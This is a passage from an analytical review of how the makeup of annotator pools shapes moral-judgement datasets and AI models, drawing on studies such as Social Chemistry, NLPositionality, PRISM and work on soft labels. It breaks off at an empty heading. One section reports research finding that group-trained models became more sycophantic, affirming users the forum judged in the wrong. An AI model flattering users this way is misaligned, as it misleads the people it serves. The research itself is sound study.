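Forcing players to choose between two outcomes can also obscure what they believe. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) report in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* that a majority preferred the car to hit overweight people rather than athletes, and they argue that nobody should program this preference into a machine. They quote a critic of the project, Jaques, on the difference between a person's choice and a machine's: "An algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy." Some players may not have wanted the preference programmed either. Someone who thinks a car should ignore people's weight still had to pick one of the outcomes, and a slight leaning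 looks the same in the data as a firm conviction.

### Who labelled the Norm Bank

The Norm Bank's sources used far fewer people, mostly paid crowdworkers. Fraser and colleagues gathered what the original papers report about them.

| Collection | White | Age | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 89% | 66% under 40 | 80% had at least some college |
| Moral Stories | 77% | 56% under 40 | 89% had some college |
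| Social Bias Frames | 82% | average 36 | – |
| ETHICS | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Scruples | not reported | not reported | not reported |

Social Chemistry matters most because it supplies the bulk of the Norm Bank. Of its 137 workers, 94% had spent at least ten years in the United States, and only 7%, about ten people, were Black. These are percentages of workers, not of labels, so a few workers could have written a large part of the data.

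The workers did not represent the United States either. Fraser and colleagues cite research showing that American workers on Mechanical Turk tend to be younger, poorer and better educated than the general population, and are more likely to be white. They also lean towards the Democrats, although none of the Norm Bank's sources recorded its own workers' politics.

*Social Bias Frames* (2019) asked workers to judge whether online posts were offensive and which groups the posts targeted. Only 4% of the workers were Black, 4% Hispanic and 4% Asian. In Coyne's terms, if the labels are evidence about harm, members of the targeted groups are among the best witnesses, and this pool contained few of them.

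The data also reflect the outlook of people other than the annotators. People on Reddit wrote many of the situations, and Talat and colleagues note that Reddit's users are younger and more often male than the general population. Jiang and colleagues did not record the age or gender of the crowdworkers who assessed Delphi's written answers. These crowdworkers probably resembled the people who wrote the labels. If so, Delphi's high test score could not show whether some of its verdicts seem plausible only to people like them.

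A small check within Social Chemistry is only weak evidence that annotators' backgrounds hardly matter. When 50 workers each annotated the same 400 rules, education was the only trait with a detectable link to the good-to-bad grade, and the link was tiny. But the workers were grading the judgement expressed in each rule, so the grades could reveal little about their own views. Almost all of the workers were also American.

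Recruitment has not changed everywhere since then. *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026) presents a new dataset on how warm or competent a text makes people seem, a subject related to morality. Of its annotators, 73.6% were white and 86% were born in the United States or the United Kingdom.

### Asking people in other countries

Knowing who is missing from a pool of annotators is not enough to establish whether they would have answered differently. Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *NLPositionality* by asking new annotators to judge 300 items from Social Chemistry. They used LabintheWild, a website where unpaid volunteers take part in studies to learn about themselves, and collected 11,294 judgements from 612 people. The team chose the items partly because they were controversial, so the results probably overstate disagreement about Social Chemistry as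 a whole.

The table groups volunteers by the country where they had lived longest. For each group, the team averaged the answers to each item and calculated the correlation between these averages and the dataset's labels. A correlation of 1 would be perfect. The table also gives Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement within a group and is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement.

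| Region | Judgements | Alpha | Correlation with Social Chemistry | With Delphi | With GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking | 8,289 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Confucian | 528 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Baltic | 140 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Protestant Europe | 706 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Catholic Europe | 452 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| West and South Asia | 413 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
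| Orthodox Europe | 426 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| African-Islamic | 316 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Latin America | 281 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

Sample size could account for much of the drop from 0.76 to 0.45, so the drop is not strong evidence that Social Chemistry fits Latin America badly. Volunteers from English-speaking countries gave about 28 judgements per item, and those from Latin America gave fewer than one. Carelessness and misreading add noise to any single answer, and averaging 28 answers removes most of it. The noise left in the Latin American data lowers the correlation even if the two regions have identical views.

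Statisticians have a standard correction for this, which divides the correlation by the square root of the average's reliability. For an average of *k* answers, the reliability is roughly

*k*α / (1 + (*k* − 1)α)

where α is the alpha in the table. For the English-speaking group this is 0.97, and the correlation hardly moves, from 0.76 to 0.77. If the Latin American volunteers gave one answer per item, their reliability is 0.33 and their correlation rises from 0.45 to 0.78. The gap disappears.

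That result can't be trusted, because the same calculation gives the African-Islamic group a correlation of about 1.2, which is impossible. Either the answers were spread less evenly than the calculation assumes, or the alphas are unreliable. The significance tests also suggest that the answers were spread unevenly. The Latin American correlation of 0.47 with GPT-4 fails Santy and colleagues' strict threshold, but a correlation of that size would pass if it covered more than about 80 items. The 281 judgements therefore seem to cover fewer than 80 items, with an average of at least three or four judgements each. The corrected correlation with Social Chemistry would then be 0.57 at most, so the true gap could be zero, or it could be 0.2 or more.

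Some of these figures come from very few people. Volunteers gave about 18 judgements each, so the Latin American row probably represents about 15 people and the Baltic row about eight.

The order of the regions is also hard to explain by a Western bias alone. Volunteers from Confucian countries, which include much of East Asia, matched the labels almost as well as English speakers did, while Protestant Europe scored 0.65, based on more judgements. One explanation is that East Asians who volunteer for an American research website are probably unrepresentative of their region.

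The evidence on language is firmer than the evidence on region because the groups are larger. The correlation was 0.76 for native English speakers and 0.62 for everyone else, who made 2,157 judgements. After the correction, the figures are about 0.77 and 0.68, a gap of roughly 0.09. Some of this gap could come from trouble with English rather than moral disagreement, since many items are short phrases with little context.

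The study could also hide disagreement because correlation ignores a constant difference. A society that graded every action one step more harshly than Americans would still have a correlation of 1 with them. On "telling a woman what to do", for example, women's average answer was −1.33 ("it's bad") and men's was −0.38 ("it's okay"), yet the two sexes' overall correlations with the dataset were almost identical (0.74 and 0.73). Self-selection could hide disagreement too, if the volunteers from each country were those most like American crowdworkers. Santy and colleagues acknowledge that selection bias is likely.

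### What Delphi and later models absorbed

Latin America comes last, or joint last, in all three columns of correlations. This is weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because every column uses the same few human answers, and noise in those answers lowers all three figures. Delphi matched the Baltic volunteers better than the English-speaking ones. Its training data can't easily explain this, but there were only about eight Baltic volunteers, and so small a sample could easily produce such a result.

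GPT-4 dates from 2023, and its scores provide little evidence about current models. Huang and colleagues' scores for GPT-5 on Social Chemistry show only how often the model matches the dataset's grade. A model that disagrees with one American worker might be closer to opinion in Brazil, or to nobody's opinion. Santy and colleagues designed their method to work with any model's answers, so running a current model on the same 300 items would be a cheap way to begin. A convincing comparison would also need several hundred new volunteers from outside English-speaking countries.

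Fraser and colleagues looked for the annotators' outlook in Delphi more directly, by giving it questionnaires that psychologists use on people. One has 44 statements about what makes an action right or wrong, and the team rewrote each as ten prompts. Delphi's answers gave most weight to autonomy (personal rights and freedoms), then divinity, then community. Its answers to a second questionnaire placed care and fairness above authority, purity and loyalty. On a third, which measures utilitarian views, its answers always supported the idea that everyone's welfare counts equally and never supported the idea that harming someone can be justified for a greater good.

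In surveys of Americans, this pattern is typical of young, liberal and highly educated people. Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi tends to mirror the people who labelled its data.

Their other results fit less well. They gave Delphi five stories about acts that are disgusting but harm no one, such as a family eating its dog after a car has killed it. People who think about morality in terms of autonomy usually don't condemn these acts, but Delphi judged all five wrong. It also judged 11 of 16 merely odd acts negatively, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad. Although it had rejected harming people for a greater good, it judged it acceptable to divert a runaway streetcar so that it kills one worker instead of five.

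Some of the questionnaire results may depend on wording. Delphi scored 3.5 out of 10 for treating "a religious tradition" as a moral reason and 10 out of 10 for "in accordance with the scriptures", although both are meant to measure respect for religion. In early trials it agreed with every statement on the second questionnaire. To tell the moral concerns apart, the team had to use mildly opposing versions of the statements, with words such as "sometimes" and "rarely", and compare how firmly Delphi rejected them. Fraser and colleagues also did not test UNICORN, the model that Delphi was built from, so nobody can tell how much of the liberal pattern came from the annotators and how much from ordinary internet text.

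No single verdict on abortion can represent everyone's moral views. An early version of Delphi answered "aborting a baby" with "it's murder", and a later version answered "it's acceptable". In a 2021 poll that Fraser and colleagues cite, 59% of Americans said abortion should be legal in all or most cases, and 39% said it should be illegal in all or most. The poll asked about law rather than morality, but a representative pool of annotators would presumably also have been divided. Either answer leaves out a very large minority.

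Delphi's best-known cultural mistake was to call eating with the left hand in India or Sri Lanka "normal", although many people there consider it unclean and offensive. Its answers did reflect some differences between countries' customs. Jiang and colleagues report that it called greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek normal in France and rude in Vietnam.

Delphi's mistake about eating in India has two possible causes, which need different remedies. The annotators may not have known the custom, or the examples may never have included it. Indian annotators labelling the same posts about American weddings and roommates would not have taught Delphi the custom, but American annotators might have if they had been asked about it and given a guidebook. The most reliable approach is probably to have Indian annotators write the situations as well as the verdicts. They would not have been hard to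 find, since most Mechanical Turk workers come from the United States and India.

### Religion on the annotation form

Recruiting annotators who know a culture does not guarantee that their labels will reflect that knowledge. In *The disciplinary soul of AI*, Ahmed (2026) describes a project in Bangladesh in which six native Bangla speakers, three Hindu and three Muslim, rated the toxicity of over 4,000 online posts about religious conflict on a scale from one to ten.

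One post said that hijab and peace do not go together and that people must choose one and ban the other. On the form, annotators had to mark whether the post explicitly threatened anyone with physical harm or attacked a named group. Read literally, it did neither, so under the rules it should score two or three. The young woman rating it recognised the kind of language that had preceded real violence against people like her, but she gave it the low score. Most of the annotators were students from low-income families who depended on the pay, and they understood that they could lose the work if they hesitated.

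The labels recorded the result of applying the project's rules, not the annotators' own judgement, although by the usual measures the project had chosen its annotators well. They knew the language, the region and both religions. Ahmed argues that for these communities religion is "the grammar of right and wrong itself", and that the software treated it as if it did not exist. This criticism goes further than Keane's complaint that companies reduce religions to lists of principles, because here the labels could not record even a believer's own reading of a threat.

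Ahmed's essay describes one room and one post in detail but does not report how often the annotators' own readings differed from their scores. A project could measure this by adding a second field for the score each annotator would have given without the rules. If the two scores rarely differed, the form would be distorting few judgements. If they differed mostly on posts about religion, the developer would know which rules to rewrite.

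Ahmed's team also reviewed more than 300 major papers in the field and found that researchers usually treat the majority's answer as the truth. This practice can make a representative pool of annotators worse for a religious minority than a pool that is diverse but not representative. Hindus make up about 8% of Bangladesh's population. If a developer drew three Bangladeshis at random to judge each post, 78% of the posts would have no Hindu annotator, and only about 2% would have a Hindu majority. A panel of three Hindus and three Muslims would misrepresent national opinion, but it would be much better able to notice when a post threatens either group.

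## What changes in a model when different people annotate

To show that other annotators would have produced a different model, researchers must run an experiment that changes only the annotators and compare the resulting models. A correlation between a dataset's labels and one group's opinions, like those Santy and colleagues measured, cannot show this.

### Letting different people choose the model

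The simplest such experiment varies who chooses among models that are already trained. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and rate the answers. The researchers asked each person to have two conversations about their values, two about a subject that people around them disagree on, and two about anything they liked.

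Kirk and colleagues then simulated small groups choosing a model, using samples of about 300 people each from the United States and the United Kingdom. They drew a group at random from one country, found the model it rated highest, and checked how well that model suited everyone else in that country's sample. Some groups were representative and had 10, 20, 50 or 100 members. Others had 100 members who were all men, all white, or all at least 45 years old.

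Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the population rated poorly. Groups drawn from one part of the population tended to pick models that suited outsiders less well. In one American result, 100 white raters seemed to choose better for the population as a whole than 100 representative raters did, but they left non-white people worse off. This is probably because white people are the majority, so an all-white group finds the majority's favourite more reliably. An average over the whole population doesn't show how much worse off everyone else is.

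No choice of electorate could have pleased most people. When Americans compared the most popular model with three random others, they preferred it at most 45% of the time, where chance would give 25%.

These results are for models from 2023. Groups may have favoured different models partly because they asked about different things, and chance also plays a large part. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 people at random, support spread fairly evenly over the top ten models. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, but some of that drop could be due to chance.

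Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, ran a much larger comparison at Prolific, a firm that recruits research participants and so has an interest in the result. They had 23,404 people in the US and UK compare 28 models in pairs, with quotas for 22 groups. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro still came first overall, so who did the comparing mattered more for the order of the other models than for the winner.

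Participants declared a tie 65% of the time when asked which model did better on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% of the time when asked which was better overall. When people choose their own topics, their conversations apparently seldom show a difference between the two models' ethics. A developer who wants moral judgements from a varied pool of annotators has to give them cases that call for such judgements.

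### Training on one group's ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 Americans and Germans to rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. They then trained separate copies of seven models on ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and white or Black participants, with equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each pair. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

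The last column below gives the effect of training on everyone's ratings, compared with no training.

| Groups compared | Measure | Difference between the two models | Effect of training on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | +0.083 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | +0.083 |
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 | −0.242 |

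Changing the raters' politics or ethnicity affected the model's emotional awareness more than half as much as training did. Changing their gender affected its toxicity about a seventh as much as training did. These ratios are rough because each group's training set was smaller than the full one. The rule for combining ratings could matter more than the raters' gender. Keeping only the answers on which all raters agreed shrank the toxicity effect from −0.242 to −0.039.

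Conservative and Black participants rated the same chatbot's answers as more emotionally aware than liberal and white participants did. Training on high ratings changes a model less, which may explain why the models trained on conservative and Black participants' ratings scored lower. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the trained models for emotional awareness, and its standard could also happen to be closer to that of white liberals.

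The differences appeared in all seven models, so a quirk of one model is unlikely to have caused them. But all seven learned from the same ratings, and another few hundred women and men might not produce the same gap. Agreement within each group was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38 for both women and men. Models trained on two random halves of the participants might also differ somewhat, and a fair test would compare the gender gap with that difference.

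Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) say in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* that their design lacks this comparison. They trained four small models on the survey answers of 13 American groups, defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. Groups of the same kind, such as Democrats and Republicans, had the same questions and number of training examples. The test used new questions on which the groups' most common answers differed. Before training, a model picked a given group's answer 29.1% of the time. After direct preference optimization (DPO), it picked its own group's answer 40.6% of the time and another group's 28.0%. Describing the group in a one-line prompt made little difference, with rates of 30.2% and 28.2%.

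The models initially fitted Democrats better than Republicans, and equal training roughly doubled the gap. Women's models gained about three times as much as men's and overtook them.

This method exaggerates the difference between groups because it rewards only each group's most common answer. If 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans accepted mercy killing, one model would learn to defend it and the other to oppose it, although the two groups hardly disagree.

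The training also changed how the models treated people in personal conflicts. Zhao and colleagues gave the models posts from r/AmItheAsshole whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, excluding posts that revealed the writer's politics or other relevant traits. Models trained on Republican answers affirmed these writers less than before in all four cases, while models trained on Democratic answers affirmed them more in three of the four. A developer who changes the annotators for one set of questions may therefore change a model's moral responses elsewhere.

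### When all the answers on offer are alike

Recruiting varied annotators achieves little if the answers they compare are all alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer a reply that draws on the user's faith, and others a secular one. If every candidate reply is secular, a religious annotator can only choose the best secular reply, and the data will not show that they wanted one that draws on faith.

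To find out how often this happens, the team surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with a nationally representative sample in each country. Participants chose between replies written to express traditional or secular values, and to favour security or self-expression. Every country had substantial numbers of people with each combination of values. But 21 language models, answering the same prompts in English, almost always gave secular replies that favoured self-expression. Those replies suited 41% of the people surveyed.

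Newer models show a similar pattern. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, asked 25 models for advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether a frightened manager should admit this to the team. Even on dilemmas that split people evenly, ten models from different families agreed with one another at least 83% of the time on average.

Developers usually produce candidate replies by sampling a model several times. With that method, only 15% of sets of four replies contained one that expressed traditional values. Zhang and colleagues raised this to 60% by asking a single model to write four replies that represent diverse values. In 1,000 comparisons, an annotator with traditional values would then have 600 chances to express them instead of 150. Getting 600 chances by recruitment alone would take 4,000 comparisons.

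The team tested the effect on training by using GPT-4o as an annotator that always chose the reply closest to one value. When the candidate replies came from ordinary sampling, the trained models expressed that value barely more than the originals, even if the candidates came from 21 different models. With deliberately varied candidates, the trained models won about 70–90% of comparisons with the originals. GPT-4o also judged these comparisons, and its labels were right only 78–86% of the time on a hand-checked set. Even so, the experiment isolates the candidates' effect well, because the annotator was the same throughout. Real annotators choose less consistently by a single value, so their choices would probably change a model less.

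The earlier experiments may have hidden some of the differences between groups because the replies people chose from were too similar. Participants in PRISM chose between ordinary replies from 21 models, and Ali and colleagues took all their replies from one model. Zhang and colleagues used varied replies for their own dataset, Community Alignment, and collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators. Two thirds of the comparisons were in languages other than English.

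### How much demographics explain

Demographic groups may well matter less than these experiments suggest. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate about 40 social media comments each. They treat offensiveness as a moral judgement about which language is wrong. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in the ratings, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for world regions.

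Participants also answered a 36-statement questionnaire about six moral concerns. Two of these, care (concern about harm to others) and purity (concern about bodily and spiritual contamination), helped explain the differences between regions. People who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, compared with 0.05 points for purity.

It would be a mistake to credit the whole 39.5% to moral outlook. That share covers everything that makes one person's ratings consistently higher than another's, including a habit of using the top of the scale. The measured effect of care is much smaller. Even if care scores had a standard deviation of one point, which would be wide on a five-point scale, they would explain only about 1% of the variance in ratings:

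(0.14 × 1)² / 1.35² ≈ 0.011

where 1.35 is roughly the standard deviation of the ratings. The other concerns may add something, but the study gives stronger evidence that individuals differ than that a questionnaire can capture how.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether knowing annotators' demographic groups helps to predict their labels. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring what an individual does from a group's average. They used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans and trained a model with a separate output for each annotator. They then added components shared by everyone of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they also assigned annotators to groups at random.

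None of this made a significant difference. For women's labels, the model scored 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with the real groups and 62.4 with random ones, on a scale where 100 is perfect. But the model had already learned from each person's own labels, about 22 on average, and gender adds little once those are known. Gender could still help predict the labels of someone who has not annotated anything yet.

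Taubenfeld and colleagues found very little difference between groups of human raters. Their 550 raters judged which of two actions was better in 2,262 dilemmas. Men chose the more empathetic option 43% of the time and women 41%. Americans and people from England both chose it 42% of the time, and the largest gap between age groups was six percentage points.

Groups could disagree a lot and still have similar averages. If men favoured empathy only in dilemmas about work and women only in dilemmas about family, both could still average 42%. The team also designed the scenarios so that sometimes one action was clearly better and sometimes the other, which brings everyone's average closer to the middle. About 93% of the ratings came from the US and England, and the dilemmas mostly concern tact, composure and risk rather than right and wrong. The result is therefore weak evidence that nationality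 would make no difference to judgements about mercy killing.

### Why a small share of variance can decide a label

The findings about individuals mostly do not conflict with those about trained models. Suppose 45% of one group and 55% of another, equally large group accept mercy killing. The two groups have opposite majorities, but group membership explains just 1% of the variance in people's answers (0.05² / 0.25), so it is nearly useless for guessing what any one person thinks.

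How much this affects the labels depends on how many people annotate each case. With three annotators, a panel from the first group would label mercy killing acceptable 42.5% of the time, and one from the second group 57.5%. With 1,001, the two panels would give opposite labels almost every time, because majority voting amplifies a small lean in each group, as in the jury theorem.

Orlikowski and colleagues tried to predict individual labels, while Ali and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues trained models on the pooled answers of a group, so the weak prediction and the change in the models can both be real. It is harder to reconcile Ali and colleagues, whose groups gave clearly different average ratings, with Taubenfeld and colleagues, whose groups hardly differed. The subject may be one reason, since gender-related prompts and provocative answers seem more likely to divide men from women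 than advice about whether to confront a colleague.

### Whose opinions reward models favour

A reward model passes its annotators' preferences on to a chatbot, so its opinions are a natural place to look for their influence. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven open reward models questions from American opinion surveys and recorded the score for each possible answer. Elle converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The measure of fit is

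fit = average over all questions of (1 − distance / largest possible distance)

where the distance is between the model's percentages and the group's, and a fit of 1 is a perfect match.

How well the reward models fit people's views overall depended mainly on the model. On questions drawn from PRISM, fit ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across all participants. The order in which groups were best matched varied less between models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the survey questions. The models were closest to people in the American South and people with less formal education. Prompting them for a particular group's view did not remove the bias.

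This is surprising, because Zhao and colleagues describe chat models as leaning towards left-of-centre American opinions. The way the measure works may explain the result. Suppose a reward model scores two answers almost equally, which gives 50% each. Its fit is 0.95 with a group that splits 55–45 and 0.70 with one that splits 80–20, although it favours neither answer. More divided groups would then look better represented by every such model. Comparing the models with one that always gives equal scores would show how much of the ranking comes from this effect.

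The study also cannot show whether annotators caused the pattern. The seven models, all from around 2023, differ in their training data and in the language models they started from. To isolate the annotators' influence, researchers would need to train several reward models from the same language model on the same pairs of answers, using different people's labels for each model.

### What two student raters can establish

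In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated driverless car on the moral preferences of two college students. In each of 200 scenarios a collision was unavoidable, and the car could keep going, swerve left or swerve right. The students compared pairs of outcomes, and a reward model learned from their choices. The team then checked how often the car chose the action that would hit the fewest pedestrians.

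It did so in 42.5% of test scenarios. When the team replaced the students' feedback with a reward written in advance, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the students had rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over saving the most lives, and that the car learned this preference from them.

The comparison shows that human feedback can pull a system away from a rule it could otherwise learn, which even one rater could demonstrate. It does not show that the car learned a moral preference. Swerving left was correct in half of the 200 scenarios, so a car that always swerved left would have scored about 50%. The trained car swerved right but never left. A dislike of intervening would discourage swerving in both directions, so a training failure seems at least as likely, unless the scenarios usually put the self-sacrificing option on the right. The two scores also may not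 be comparable, since 90.3% of the 40 test scenarios is not a whole number.

Two raters are too few to show much about what people in general prefer, as Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge. Even two randomly chosen people who both favoured self-sacrifice would show, with 95% confidence, only that more than about 22% of the population does (0.22² is about 0.05), and these two raters were not chosen at random.

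Detailed information about annotators can't show how moral outlook affects their labels if there are too few of them. *MFTCXplain* (2025), a dataset of hate speech with moral labels, used one annotator each for Persian, Italian and English and two for Portuguese. All of them completed questionnaires on moral outlook, personality, politics and religion. But with only one Italian annotator, the effect of moral outlook can't be separated from the effect of everything else about that person.

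### Recruiting by quota or by moral outlook

Demographic quotas are easy to fill where a recruitment firm already knows its members' age, gender and ethnicity and a census supplies the targets, but they are harder to fill outside a few countries. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up to PRISM, describes matching census quotas as feasible only for the US and UK samples. PRISM paid participants £9 an hour for about 70 minutes, or £10.50 each, for a total of about £16,000 for all 1,500 before fees. Community Alignment paid between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on the annotator's country and education.

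Measuring moral outlook adds little to the cost. If the 36-statement questionnaire takes six minutes, it costs 90p per person at PRISM's rate, or £1,350 for 1,500 people. Recruiting by outlook is more expensive, because the developer has to test people before knowing whether to keep them. Finding one person with an outlook that one in 20 people hold would take 20 tests on average and cost £18, which is more than PRISM paid each person for the whole task. The developer would also need a separate random survey to know how much weight to give each outlook.

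Developers can also group annotators by how they label. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) identifies types such as people who see a moral issue in most texts and people who rarely do. This needs no questionnaire, but developers have to pay for a fair number of labels before they know each person's type.

Asking a language model to play the missing groups does not work reliably, though it would be even cheaper. According to *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), giving a model a demographic profile shifts all its ratings up or down, in a direction with no reliable link to the group. The ratings move closer to those of real people only when they were already too low or too high and the shift happens to correct them.

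For most projects, the sensible choice is to recruit by quota and also measure moral outlook. *D3CODE* (2024), the dataset from Davani and colleagues' 4,309 participants, did this by recruiting from eight world regions and giving everyone the questionnaire. The developer can then see which outlooks are scarce and pay for screening only where needed. A quota for political views is also worthwhile, though PRISM's census samples did not have one. Political views take one question to measure, are probably more closely related to moral outlook than age or gender is, and produced the largest differences between models in both training experiments, though only by a narrow margin in Ali and colleagues' experiment.

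## Annotators who disagree, and how their judgements are combined

Annotators with different moral outlooks will often judge the same case differently. Suppose two patients need the one available kidney. Patient A would gain 10 years of life, has waited for five years and has an elderly dependent. Patient B would gain 20 years, has waited for three and has no dependents, but is obese. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) put this choice to people in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, and 52.9% of the answers favoured A.

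Four things can produce a split like this:

- **Slips.** An annotator misreads the case or clicks the wrong button.
- **Unclear cases.** The description leaves something out, and annotators fill the gap differently. One might assume that obesity makes the transplant riskier, and another might not.
- **Instability.** The same person would answer differently tomorrow.
- **Settled moral difference.** Some people consistently put years of life first, and others time on the waiting list.

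When annotators disagree, a developer should correct slips, rewrite unclear cases, ask annotators whose judgements are unstable again, and keep differences that reflect settled views. But a developer can rarely tell from a single round of labels which of these four causes produced a disagreement, and agreement statistics such as Krippendorff's alpha do not distinguish between them.

*Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from tweets that annotators labelled with the moral concerns they express. "No justice, no peace" received the label "degradation", which looks like a slip. A tweet about Freddie Gray, who died after Baltimore police arrested him, received "harm", "cheating", "betrayal" and other labels, probably because it raises several concerns. For a tweet celebrating the arrest of the six officers, the label depended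 on what the annotator thought of the police. In the data, all three tweets simply show low agreement.

### How often people change their own answers

Boerstler and colleagues gave participants 60 choices per session about which patient should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six choices appeared in every session, three meant to be obvious and three meant to be contested. The team shuffled the patients' positions and the order of the facts to make the repeated choices harder to recognise. A person's stability on a choice is the share of their answers that match the one they gave most often.

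In the larger experiment (52 people), average stability was 99.0–99.6% on the obvious choices and 85.8–87.9% on the contested ones. In the smaller one (19 people), only one choice turned out to be contested, and stability on it was 89.7%. People therefore went against their own usual answer about 10–14% of the time on contested choices and no more than 1% of the time on obvious ones. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to all six choices.

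A second label would differ from the first more often than these figures suggest. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, two of their answers will differ 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). The measure also overstates the consistency of people who have no view, since a person who tossed a coin on all 20 occasions would score about 59%.

Slips explain little of the instability, because they should be about as common on obvious choices, where people almost never changed their answers. At least half of the disagreement over patients A and B comes from differences between people that lasted for the two weeks. Two answers from different people disagree about half the time (2 × 0.529 × 0.471 = 0.50), while two answers from the same person disagree at most about a quarter of the time. If nobody had a settled view, the two rates would be the same.

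Haste doesn't seem to cause the instability. When choosing between A and B, people took an average of 13.7 seconds to give answers that went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds to give the others. The number of facts to compare doesn't explain it either, since the patients in one of the obvious choices also differed in all five facts.

The best predictor was how close the call was. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each fact, added up the weights to score each patient, and modelled the choice as

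P(choose A) = σ(score of A − score of B)

which is the same formula that ETHICS uses to compare how pleasant two situations are. On contested choices, the closer the two scores, the less stable the answers, with a correlation of 0.43 between the gap and stability. The test is partly circular, because about a fifth of the answers behind the weights came from the repeated choices, and wavering between two patients itself brings their scores closer. If the finding holds, it is awkward for training, because close calls reveal the most about where a person draws the line.

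Some people who change their answers may be indifferent between the two patients. If so, their view is stable, and a form with an "either" option would record it better than a forced choice.

The team also trained a small model on each session of each person's answers. Models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 79.6% of all possible choices, only slightly more than the 73.4% for models of two different people. Much of people's apparent inconsistency between sessions comes from the small amount of data. Each single-session model learned from about 60 answers, while each model of a whole person learned from as many as 600. Even for an artificial participant who followed a fixed rule, models from different sessions agreed only 88.6% of the time.

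The participants were mostly American and had no stake in the outcome, and doctors or patients might change their answers less often. Boerstler and colleagues also cite earlier research on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, in which 8–20% of participants switched sides between sessions. A developer who asked the same annotators again a week later, even about a few hundred cases, would learn how much of the disagreement is likely to last.

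### What a divided case teaches a model

Suppose that 60% of a population find an act acceptable, that each person's view is settled, and that the developer wants the label to match the majority's view. By the same arithmetic as in the jury theorem, the majority vote of a random panel of three produces the right label 65% of the time. The rest of the time, the act is labelled wrong even though most people accept it. All three panel members agree 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), so a filter that keeps only unanimous cases would keep more than a quarter of acts as divisive as this one, and they would appear in the dataset as clear cases.

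Estimating the 60% itself takes many more people. For the estimate to fall within ten points of the truth 95% of the time, the panel needs about

1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1² ≈ 92

members, and to get within five points it needs about 369.

The label then determines what the model learns. For a case with two possible verdicts, training usually minimises the loss

−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

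where *p* is the probability the model gives to "acceptable" and *y* is the label. A majority label sets *y* to 1, and a soft label sets it to 0.6.

| Model's probability of "acceptable" | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.85 |

Training on the majority label pushes the model's confidence towards 100%, because the loss keeps falling as its confidence rises. If the model is trained on the soft label instead, the loss is lowest when its confidence is exactly 60%.

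This assumes that the model can tell the case apart from all the others. If the data contain thousands of similar cases, each with its own panel, the model instead learns the average of their labels. That average would be 65% for majority labels from panels of three and about 98% for majority labels from panels of 101. For single labels from randomly chosen people it would be 60%, because no vote has removed the minority's answers. Larger panels make each majority label more reliable but also make the model more certain about a question that divides people.

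A soft label needs a reasonable number of votes to be accurate. With three annotators, it can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) examines keeping the individual votes and showing the model one of them at a time, chosen at random. On average, this gives the same training objective as the soft label. In tests on images, training on individual votes worked better than training on soft labels when each image had few votes, and equally well when it had many.

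### Whether soft labels help in practice

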